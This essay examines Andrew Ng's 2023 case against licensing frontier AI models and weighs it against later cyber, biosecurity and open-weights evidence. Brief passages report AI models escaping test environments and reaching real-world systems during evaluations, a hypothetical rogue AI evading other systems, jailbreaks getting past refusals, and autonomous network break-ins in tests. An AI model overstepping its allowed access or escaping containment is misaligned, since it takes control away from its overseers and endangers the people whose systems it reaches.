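# Andrew Ng's objection to licensing frontier AI models

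## The 2023 proposals to license AI developers and Ng's answer

Andrew Ng opposes requiring companies to get a government license to build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. In 2023 the standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licenses for such models that May, and two senators did the same in September. Ng attacked the idea in a series of statements between October and December.

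Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and later the online teaching companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI. He was also chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu and teaches at Stanford, where Altman was once his student, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023).

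### What a license is

A license is permission that a company must get from the government before it does something, and that the government can refuse or later withdraw. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and works, and the agency can withdraw its approval if problems appear.

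Other duties are lighter because a company can go ahead with its product without waiting for approval. Registration requires a company to tell the government who it is and what it makes. Reporting requires it to hand over specified information, such as test results, and in an audit an outsider checks its conduct against a standard. A regulator may still punish a company that skips any of these. The distinction matters here because several of the people involved, including Ng, did not consistently separate licensing from the lighter duties.

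### What Altman and OpenAI proposed

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In his fairly cautious prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". This wording left Congress free to require registration instead of a license.

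Altman went further once the questions began. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that a commission licenses nuclear power plants and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take it away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, including one to check whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, wanted a review modeled on the FDA's, in which a developer would have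 to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind later systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define the scope of a law, he said it should not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open-source models, researchers that are doing work at a smaller scale". He said these groups might still need some rules, but the law should draw the line at systems "that need to be licensed in a very intense way".

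Altman offered Ossoff two ways to draw that line. The easier one uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers write as a power of ten (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, and compute-gated licensing requires a license only above such a threshold. Altman warned that the number would have to change, and could fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named models that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents. He gave no figure for either kind of threshold.

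Another of Altman's answers fits Ng's later suspicions rather well. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology, Altman said he expected only a small number of developers at the leading edge. He saw both benefits and danger in that, and one benefit was that the government would have fewer developers to watch.

OpenAI put the exemption in writing six days after the hearing. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for AI far more capable than people. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Under the heading "What's not in scope", they wrote that companies and open-source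 projects should be free to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies.

This exemption depends on how capable a model is, not on size or openness. That distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (Ng and others usually call these "open source", a term that strictly also covers the code and the training data.) As Altman described his proposal, an open-weight developer well behind the frontier would not have needed a license unless it caught up.

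### What the senators proposed

In September 2023, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published their own, much broader outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. They proposed an independent oversight body that would register and license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies whose models are used in "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

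The outline contains no numerical threshold and no exemption for small companies, researchers or open developers. It also names GPT-4, a model already on the market, although Altman had told Hirono that existing models did not call for a licensing agency. A start-up selling facial recognition would need a license however little computing power it had used. The senators did anticipate a common complaint about licensing, that it can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated companies instead of the public. To guard against this, they asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

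Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress did not enact the framework. When Ng began his campaign, the licensing proposals existed only in Altman's testimony, a company blog post and a short outline, which differed on who would need a license.

Not every large, established technology company wanted licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness at the May hearing, urged Congress to write rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She opposed a new agency, and when Graham pressed her on licenses, she conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need one. Ng took a similar position five months later.

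### Ng's statements from October to December 2023

Ng's attack on licensing drew wide attention at the end of October through an interview with *The Australian Financial Review*, a business newspaper. He said that two bad ideas, that AI could drive humanity extinct and that burdensome licensing would make AI safer, together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licenses for AI. SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying that licensing would "crush innovation" and that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. He also said he favored "thoughtful regulation".

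Many people remember the interview for an accusation that large technology companies were lying. The newspaper probably chose that word. It appears in the article's headline, preserved in Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023), a news aggregator's listing dated 30 October. Business Insider repeated the word in a summary, but the sentences it quoted from Ng refer to "creating fear" and a "weapon for lobbyists". VentureBeat did attribute "lying" to Ng in quotation marks, but it quoted only that word, not the sentence around it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and Ng's ally in this dispute, said that he had not used the word himself and that some of the worried executives were sincere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that spring, disputed the charge of a corporate conspiracy outright.

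Ng was more careful in his own newsletter, The Batch. In his Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that he had sought out people who worry about extinction and found their arguments "frustratingly vague". He accepted that many of them were sincere but argued that others had something to gain. Individuals could get attention and speaking fees, nonprofits could raise money, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by looking tough on technology companies. He also wrote that lobbyists for large companies, some of which would prefer not to compete with open-source models, were telling policymakers that governments "should require licenses for large AI models". He argued that such a rule would impede open-source development and dramatically slow innovation.

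The word "large" shows that Ng knew the proposals had a size limit. But he did not discuss the exemption OpenAI had published in May or explain how a license for large models would reach developers of small ones.

A much-quoted sentence from the same days begins "My greatest fear for the future of AI" and warns that overhyped risks will let lobbyists push through rules that suppress open source. VentureBeat attributed it to the newsletter, but the letter in the newsletter's archive does not contain it. In that letter, Ng mentions only "a fear of mine" that sensational claims about extinction will do serious harm. The sentence may come from a social media post, since the VentureBeat article also drew on posts on X and LinkedIn, but where it first appeared is unconfirmed.

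In mid-November, Ng extended his criticism beyond licensing in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), another letter in The Batch. The letter is directed at the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, and at what Ng called "onerous reporting requirements" for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other software runs. It does not mention licenses. Ng argued that governments should regulate applications, such as a chat service or a medical device, rather than the underlying technology, the foundation model. Most of his case rests on this distinction. He also described a motive he had not mentioned before: some people in Washington wanted to slow the release of open models to keep them from America's adversaries. Ng thought the harm would outweigh the benefit, and he expected most other countries to fall further behind if open models became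 harder to get.

Ng made the same case that week in a World Economic Forum panel discussion, published as *State of Generative AI* (2023). He argued that you should not add friction to something you want more of, and that rules on the technology add friction to creating intelligence. He accepted transparency, safety rules and auditing for a company that serves a billion users, since it can afford to comply. But he argued that putting a similar burden on start-ups would let the leading companies keep newcomers from following them.

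Ng (2023) gave the fullest version in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. The forum was a series of closed-door sessions that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted with three colleagues. Ng took part in the eighth session, on 6 December 2023, and AI Fund, his investment company, published the statement on 11 December. He wrote that licensing and "burdensome reporting requirements" would "pull up the ladder" on new entrants. He rejected the compute threshold as a measure of danger, comparing it to regulating electric motors by their horsepower, and gave an illustrative calculation that put the risk of extinction from a rogue AI at one in ten million over a century.

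Ng used much of the statement to propose regulation. He wanted rules for medical devices, loan underwriting, self-driving cars and social media, with stricter requirements for applications that could do more harm or had more users. A chatbot with 100 million users would face heavier duties than a research project with 100. He wanted government agencies, academics and journalists to be able to get relevant information from the largest platforms, and Congress to extend a pending transparency bill for social media to any company that delivers content to a large audience. He also asked for more money for federal agencies to estimate how likely the various catastrophes are. None of this requires anyone to get permission before training a model, and the duties would still fall mainly on big companies. Ng would identify those companies by how many people they reach, rather than by what their models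 can do, as Altman would have done.

### The objection as three claims

Ng never set the argument out as a numbered list, but these statements contain three separate claims:

1. Licensing targets the technology instead of its uses. A model is a general-purpose tool, and the harm, along with the proper place for rules, lies in particular applications.
2. Licensing burdens open developers and protects incumbents, the companies that already hold a leading position in the market. They can afford to comply and their challengers often cannot.
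3. Exaggerated fear drives the demand for licensing, and part of that fear comes from people and companies who profit from it.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A company can ask for licensing out of self-interest and still be right that the public needs it, so the claim about motives does not by itself show that the policy is wrong. Ng had an interest too, since AI Fund backs start-ups, which gain from cheap and open models. The claim about burdens depends heavily on how the rules are drafted. It fits Blumenthal and Hawley's outline, which had no exemptions, much better than Altman's proposal, which on its face left small developers alone. The claim about technology and uses is the hardest to answer with an exemption, because a license that bound only three companies would still regulate building a model, regardless of how anyone later used it.

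## Whether to regulate AI models or their uses

Ng argued that licensing targets the technology instead of its uses. In his Senate statement, he described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, with too many uses to list. Some people will use it to do harm, as they do with electricity. He wanted the law to regulate particular uses, because that is where regulators can see what might go wrong.

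### Technology and application

Ng's main example is the electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. It is hard to say what makes a motor safe without knowing what it will power, but fairly easy to say what makes a car safe. Ng drew the same line for AI. A model is still technology, "essentially a piece of math", while it is in a company's data center and engineers can test it but no customer can use it. It becomes an application when someone builds it into software for a particular purpose like diagnosing disease. Regulators can then decide which results they want, such as better healthcare, and which they do not, such as medical products with false claims.

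Ng also used the motor analogy to argue that the amount of computation used to develop a model is a poor guide to its danger. A 100-horsepower motor can drive an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor can drive a powerful blender, but either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng wrote that it makes sense to regulate medical devices and weapons, but not motors. He argued that even a small model can give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control a weapon.

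Ng conceded that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones. This matters more than he allowed, because supporters of licensing need only show that some serious harms become possible, or much easier, with the most capable models. They do not need to show that every large model is dangerous or that every small one is safe. How well regulators can identify the most capable models by computing power is a separate question.

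### Stricter rules for applications with more users

Ng's alternative was to give each sector its own rules, which would become stricter as the possible harm grew. He judged harm by the nature of the application and by how many people use it. A medical device can kill, for example, while a chat service mostly risks misinforming people. His precedent was the US workplace safety agency, which requires more of large employers than of small ones. Similarly, a chatbot with 100 million users would face heavier duties than a research project with 100, and a start-up would face those duties only once it had grown.

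Reach is a good measure of harms that add up user by user. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will mislead very roughly a million times as many people if it has a million times as many users. But reach is a poor measure when a single user can do most of the damage. A model that could help someone attack a power grid might be more dangerous with 100 users, one of them malicious, than a weaker model with 100 million. Ng's scheme would put the first model in the lightest tier. The attack would still be illegal, but the attacker would not submit the application to a regulator for review.

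### Ng's estimate of extinction risk

Ng also argued that people overrate the chance of an AI catastrophe, partly because they tend to overestimate the likelihood of disasters they can easily picture. He proposed making a Fermi estimate instead, which involves breaking an event into steps, guessing the probability of each and multiplying those probabilities. He worked through the example of a rogue AI causing human extinction within 100 years, and put the probability of each step below the figure in the middle column. The figures in the right-hand column are hypothetical and included only for illustration.

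| Step | Ng's figure | Illustrative alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 1% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to detect or stop it | 1% | 20% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | 1% | 5% |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. He meant it mainly to demonstrate the method, but he added that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

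Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier steps as given. If the steps are A, B and C, then P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Ng justified his 1% for B by pointing to society's growing ability to spot AI risks. But the calculation needs the chance that the other systems fail when one leading system has already gone wrong. If developers train their systems on similar data with similar methods, the others may well share the flaw. A system that can escape detection is also probably better than most at acquiring dangerous abilities. If the three percentages are instead overall probabilities that ignore these links, the combined risk could be as high as 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which is what it would be if B and C always followed from A.

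The illustrative column is less extreme, raising A tenfold, B twentyfold and C fivefold, which together make the result 1,000 times larger. With a world population of about eight billion, Ng's figure implies 800 expected deaths over a century and the alternative implies 800,000. A calculation this sensitive to its inputs cannot really settle whether the benefits of licensing outweigh its drawbacks, but people can use it to find which step they disagree about.

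Ng put A so low because he thought AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. These incidents fall far short of a decision to wipe out humanity, but they give some reason to doubt that knowing what people want will keep a model within its limits.

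The estimate also covers only extinction. Ng suggested making similar estimates for cyberattacks and bioweapons but gave no numbers, and the case for regulating frontier models depends at least as much on those risks as on extinction.

### The case for regulating the model itself

The most detailed early version of that case was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in July 2023, a few months before Ng's campaign. It dealt with highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. They accepted that the models then on the market did not appear to have such abilities. Licensing was one of several options they considered, mainly for releasing a model and possibly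 for developing one. They thought sector-specific rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons.

One is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly (the authors noted that researchers dispute this). People also find new abilities after release, by training the model further or connecting it to other software. Cyberattack skills now fit this pattern fairly well. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sees these skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Developers did have some warning. In August 2026, before releasing its Astra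 model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber capability. The pace of improvement was harder to foresee. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months the following February, and newer models then exceeded the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

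Safeguards on a released model can also fail. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for wording that gets around the refusals. In OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through. Anderljung and colleagues agreed with Ng that the same output can be helpful or harmful depending on context the developer cannot see. But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that someone should examine a model before its public release if the developer can neither foresee its harmful uses nor reliably block them.

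The remaining problem is that capabilities spread beyond a model's developer. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but using one cost very little, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Others can obtain its capabilities if the developer releases it openly, or by imitating or stealing it. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted the weights online. More recently, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed their lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks, which it had estimated at 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in frontier capabilities.

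According to these arguments, some of the danger exists in the model before anyone builds an application. A thief can steal a model before its developer has sold anything, and a criminal who downloads one never creates a product for a sector regulator to inspect. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic completed Claude Mythos Preview, which it reported could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of infrastructure providers so they could strengthen their defenses. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that no regulator could have required this restriction, and notes reports that unauthorized users gained access anyway.

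The essay recommends licenses for the largest training runs and a power to pause the release of a dangerous model. The pause power would not restrict training or testing, which meets part of Ng's complaint, but it would still apply to the model rather than to a particular use.

### Where the motor analogy fails

A motor supplies only power, so a bioweapons laboratory with a bigger motor needs just as many biologists. A sufficiently capable model, however, could supply some of the expertise or carry out part of the plan. A manufacturer also chooses a motor's horsepower and can measure it exactly, whereas general-purpose models gain cyberattack skills whether or not their developers want them to. People can also copy a model millions of times at almost no cost, which they can't do with a motor.

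Other parts of the analogy are sound. Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair or exploit it. Most of the harms on Ng's own list, such as unfair lending and unsafe cars, depend on the application, so requiring a license to train models would do little about them. Anderljung and colleagues themselves left narrow models, such as one that designs toxic chemicals, to more targeted rules.

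Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, offered a different comparison in August 2026 at Ai4, a Las Vegas conference where she shared the stage with Ng and Geoffrey Hinton. She argued against treating AI models as either fully open or fully closed, and gave the example of nuclear physics, where scientists generally publish openly but governments tightly control materials such as uranium (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). Her example also bears on Ng's distinction, because uranium has peaceful uses and governments control it before anyone builds anything with it. Whether a given model is more like uranium or a motor depends on what it can do, which people can test.

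### Biological weapons

In 2023 Ng expected laboratory work to remain the main obstacle to bioweapons, and most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He compared the problem to winning an Olympic medal, which is still very difficult even though ChatGPT can tell you to find a good coach and train hard. He wanted experts to list the steps an attacker would need to take and regulators to block them. He also suggested that drug companies would first become able to create many cures quickly and cheaply, which would serve as a warning. That warning could come late, since a drug, unlike a weapon, has to be safe and effective.

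The best direct evidence mostly supports him. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted the core laboratory steps for producing a virus. Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.24 to 2.62). AI did seem to help with one task, growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group managed it, compared with 63% of the internet group.

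The trial used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Missing hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier, and bad advice is becoming less of one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Neither piece shows that novices with current models would succeed. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far existing tests fall short of estimating real-world danger. Ng's expectation was right for the models of mid-2025 but is less secure for those of late 2026.

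### Cyberattacks

Ng was more optimistic about cybersecurity. He wrote in 2023 that if AI makes flaws easier to find, the advantage lies with the defender, who can fix them. His one worry was a mismatch in AI capability, such as a hostile state with advanced AI attacking a regional bank that had nothing comparable.

Ng's emphasis had changed little by the August 2026 panel. Hinton called it "scary" that AI systems had escaped companies' closed test environments, and he cited University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses language models to find new security flaws as it spreads. Buntz reported that Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but thought hype distorted them. Ng said that training on the public internet can make a model good at anything from school exams to cyberattacks, and that he objected more broadly to the story of AI as a separate species that could take over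 the world. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* reports that he and Li complained of "fearmongering" and extreme rhetoric, and that Hinton replied that there could be problems unless people worried now. Ng's remark about training somewhat undercuts his motor analogy, because it implies that a general model can acquire a dangerous skill before anyone builds an application with it.

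Tests since then show how far that skill has advanced. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network that the AI Security Institute had simulated, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder simulated company network. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's head said his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

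The conditions favored the models in several ways. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defenses but no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as a minimum for what they can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

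These tests measure attackers' tools and cannot show who benefits overall. The evidence on defense gives Ng some support. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a single month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks as of early November, though Horne still expected one.

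His colleague Dave Chismon had argued in September that AI favors attackers for now. Martin reported that an attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked and loses little if it fails, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each of the defender's steps. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it includes a point Ng left out, that finding a flaw is only part of a defender's job.

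By 24 November the agency was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the incidents. The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Rules on how AI is used would have done little to stop them, since hacking is already a crime. Requiring licenses for new frontier models would not have removed the open models they already had. It could at most delay the spread of stronger ones, such as the two that broke into the institute's network, giving defenders more time to fix their systems.

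## Whether licensing protects incumbents and shuts out open models

Ng also argued that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. It could do so because complying takes money and time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. Developers who release their models' weights may also be unable to comply, however much they spend, because they can't control a model once people have downloaded it.

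### Costs and delay

Much of the cost of a license is fixed. A developer has to test its model, document the results and pay people to deal with the regulator, and this costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an illustrative figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half of its revenue.

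Delay also tends to hurt small companies more. A leading company can sell its existing models while the regulator considers the next one, but a start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that newcomers would need permission before they could even develop a model as good as the best existing ones.

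Licensing delays also hurt leading companies. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, pointed out that frontier developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (Ball, *What Should Be Done*, 2026). A slow regulator could therefore hurt the leader and help the company just behind it.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, drew on that experience in objecting to AI licensing. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that these licenses had created "quasi-monopolies", and that broadcasters had used their political power to wear down duties meant to promote fairness and a diversity of voices. The monopoly precedent is weaker for AI because a regulator could license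 any number of developers, while the FCC has to exclude some radio stations to prevent interference on the same frequency. The erosion of duties seems more likely to recur, since it requires only a few powerful companies with a lasting interest in the rules.

Wheeler called Altman's 2023 proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted to keep the safety standards and the new federal agency but drop the license. His example was the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, which had to meet FCC standards because it emitted a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the toy's effects on other devices and left the design to the manufacturer. Wheeler wanted similar standards for everyone who offers AI, not just the largest developers. His plan would therefore cover small open developers whom Altman would have exempted, so dropping the license might not lighten their burden.

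### License conditions that open-weight developers cannot meet

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask, block dangerous requests and cut off people who misuse it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once others run their own copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. The table shows how some plausible license conditions would apply to both kinds of developer.

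| Condition | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes | Yes |
| Give the government early access | Yes | Yes |
| Block a newly discovered kind of misuse | Yes | Only in new copies, and users can undo it |
| Report malicious users | Yes | No, unless the developer also hosts the model |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No |

Howard thought there was a more basic problem than any particular license condition, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A computer maker, for example, cannot guarantee that no customer will email a blackmail threat. If a license required such a guarantee, a developer could come close to meeting it only by keeping the model private and selling limited access, so the license would effectively ban open-weight models even if it didn't mention them.

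A license could have lighter requirements, such as the safety tests that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He wants the government to require them before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An open-weight model could take such a test, but it would probably fail more often because it would have to be safe without the safeguards a developer can maintain around a closed model. Amodei mentioned research on training methods that might narrow this gap. If the gap remains, a rule that denied a license to a dangerous open model would be working as intended, and the dispute would again be about how dangerous the model is.

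In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). K3 made it harder for supporters of licensing to argue that open models are too far behind the frontier to need a license. Although an American licensing requirement could not have stopped Moonshot from training K3, it might have stopped an American company from releasing an open competitor.

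### Concentration as a danger in itself

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would fail to contain dangerous models and would create new risks. They expected malicious developers to train models without a license. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centers, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell 44-fold. They estimated that a model like Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. The rental prices they listed imply a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million for 384 chips over 60 days, which puts their estimate at the low end, though bulk buyers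 pay less. They concluded that licensing only the largest models would buy a few years at most.

They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications run on one model, they share its security flaws. If many employers use it to screen applicants, all of them may reject the same person. The few companies in control could influence what people can say to a chatbot and what they come to believe. They could also dismiss outside critics as uninformed, which would give them more influence in later debates about regulation.

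These two arguments partly conflict. If capable models soon become so cheap to train that regulators can't police them, a license cannot keep competitors out for long. The arguments are more compatible at the frontier, where training remains expensive and most developers obey the law. There, a license could hold back law-abiding newcomers while doing little to stop criminals who use cheaper models.

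Howard worried more about power than about competition. Staff at a licensed company would have the full model while everyone else got a restricted service. As AI became more capable, outsiders would have more reason to steal the weights or seek influence at the companies and the licensing board. He thought the board might become the most powerful group in the world. His argument is speculative and depends on the best models otherwise being widely available. Even without licensing, high training costs concentrate the industry and closed developers keep their weights private. Still, Howard identified a safety risk that supporters of licensing need to weigh against its benefits.

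### Motives

Unlike these arguments about the effects of licensing, Ng's accusation that some large companies were stoking fear concerns their motives. Hinton answered on X that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat of extinction, Business Insider reported. That is a good defense of his own sincerity, but it has little bearing on the motives of companies' lobbyists, who were Ng's main target.

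LeCun only partly supported Ng. He told Hinton that both Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models. On this view, Hinton could be sincere and still help cause regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta, his employer at the time, was releasing its models openly.

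A company that would profit from a rule can still be right to support it. Smoke alarm makers would gain from a law requiring an alarm in every home, but the alarms would still save lives. You can check how common fires are and whether the alarms work without knowing the makers' motives. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) similarly argued that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that even some challengers to the leading companies wanted the government to step in.

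Sincere people can also produce rules that favor incumbents, because regulators need expertise and the leading companies have much of it. Ball, for example, proposed that government-approved private auditors examine frontier developers, starting from the developers' own safety frameworks. He thought no one was better placed than the developers to write good standards, and he acknowledged that auditors would at first be checking companies against their own rules. He may well be right about the expertise, but standards that start this way will probably be written for developers that run their models on their own servers, which could unintentionally exclude open-weight developers.

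### The open-weights letter of July 2026

After Moonshot introduced K3, US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that developers of closed models could benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. The warnings looked much like the lobbying Ng had described.

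The alignment ended that week, when Microsoft published an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposing a ban on open weights. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort. The signatories argued that open models increase competition and help defenders find weaknesses, but conceded that developers lose control of weights after release. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August more than 270 organizations had signed.

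Anthropic did not. Amodei wrote on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors. He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access to powerful models would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He suggested that a pandemic virus might take far less time to make than to defend against.

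If companies acted only to protect closed models, OpenAI and Google should not have signed the letter either. But the signatories had commercial interests too. Forlini (2026) noted in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and that Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. She suggested that OpenAI may have feared the government would start deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, since the letter does not mention licensing and the company had not explained the "national framework" it wanted for open models. Companies on both sides had commercial interests, so those interests are a poor guide to which policy is right.

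### The June 2026 license requirement

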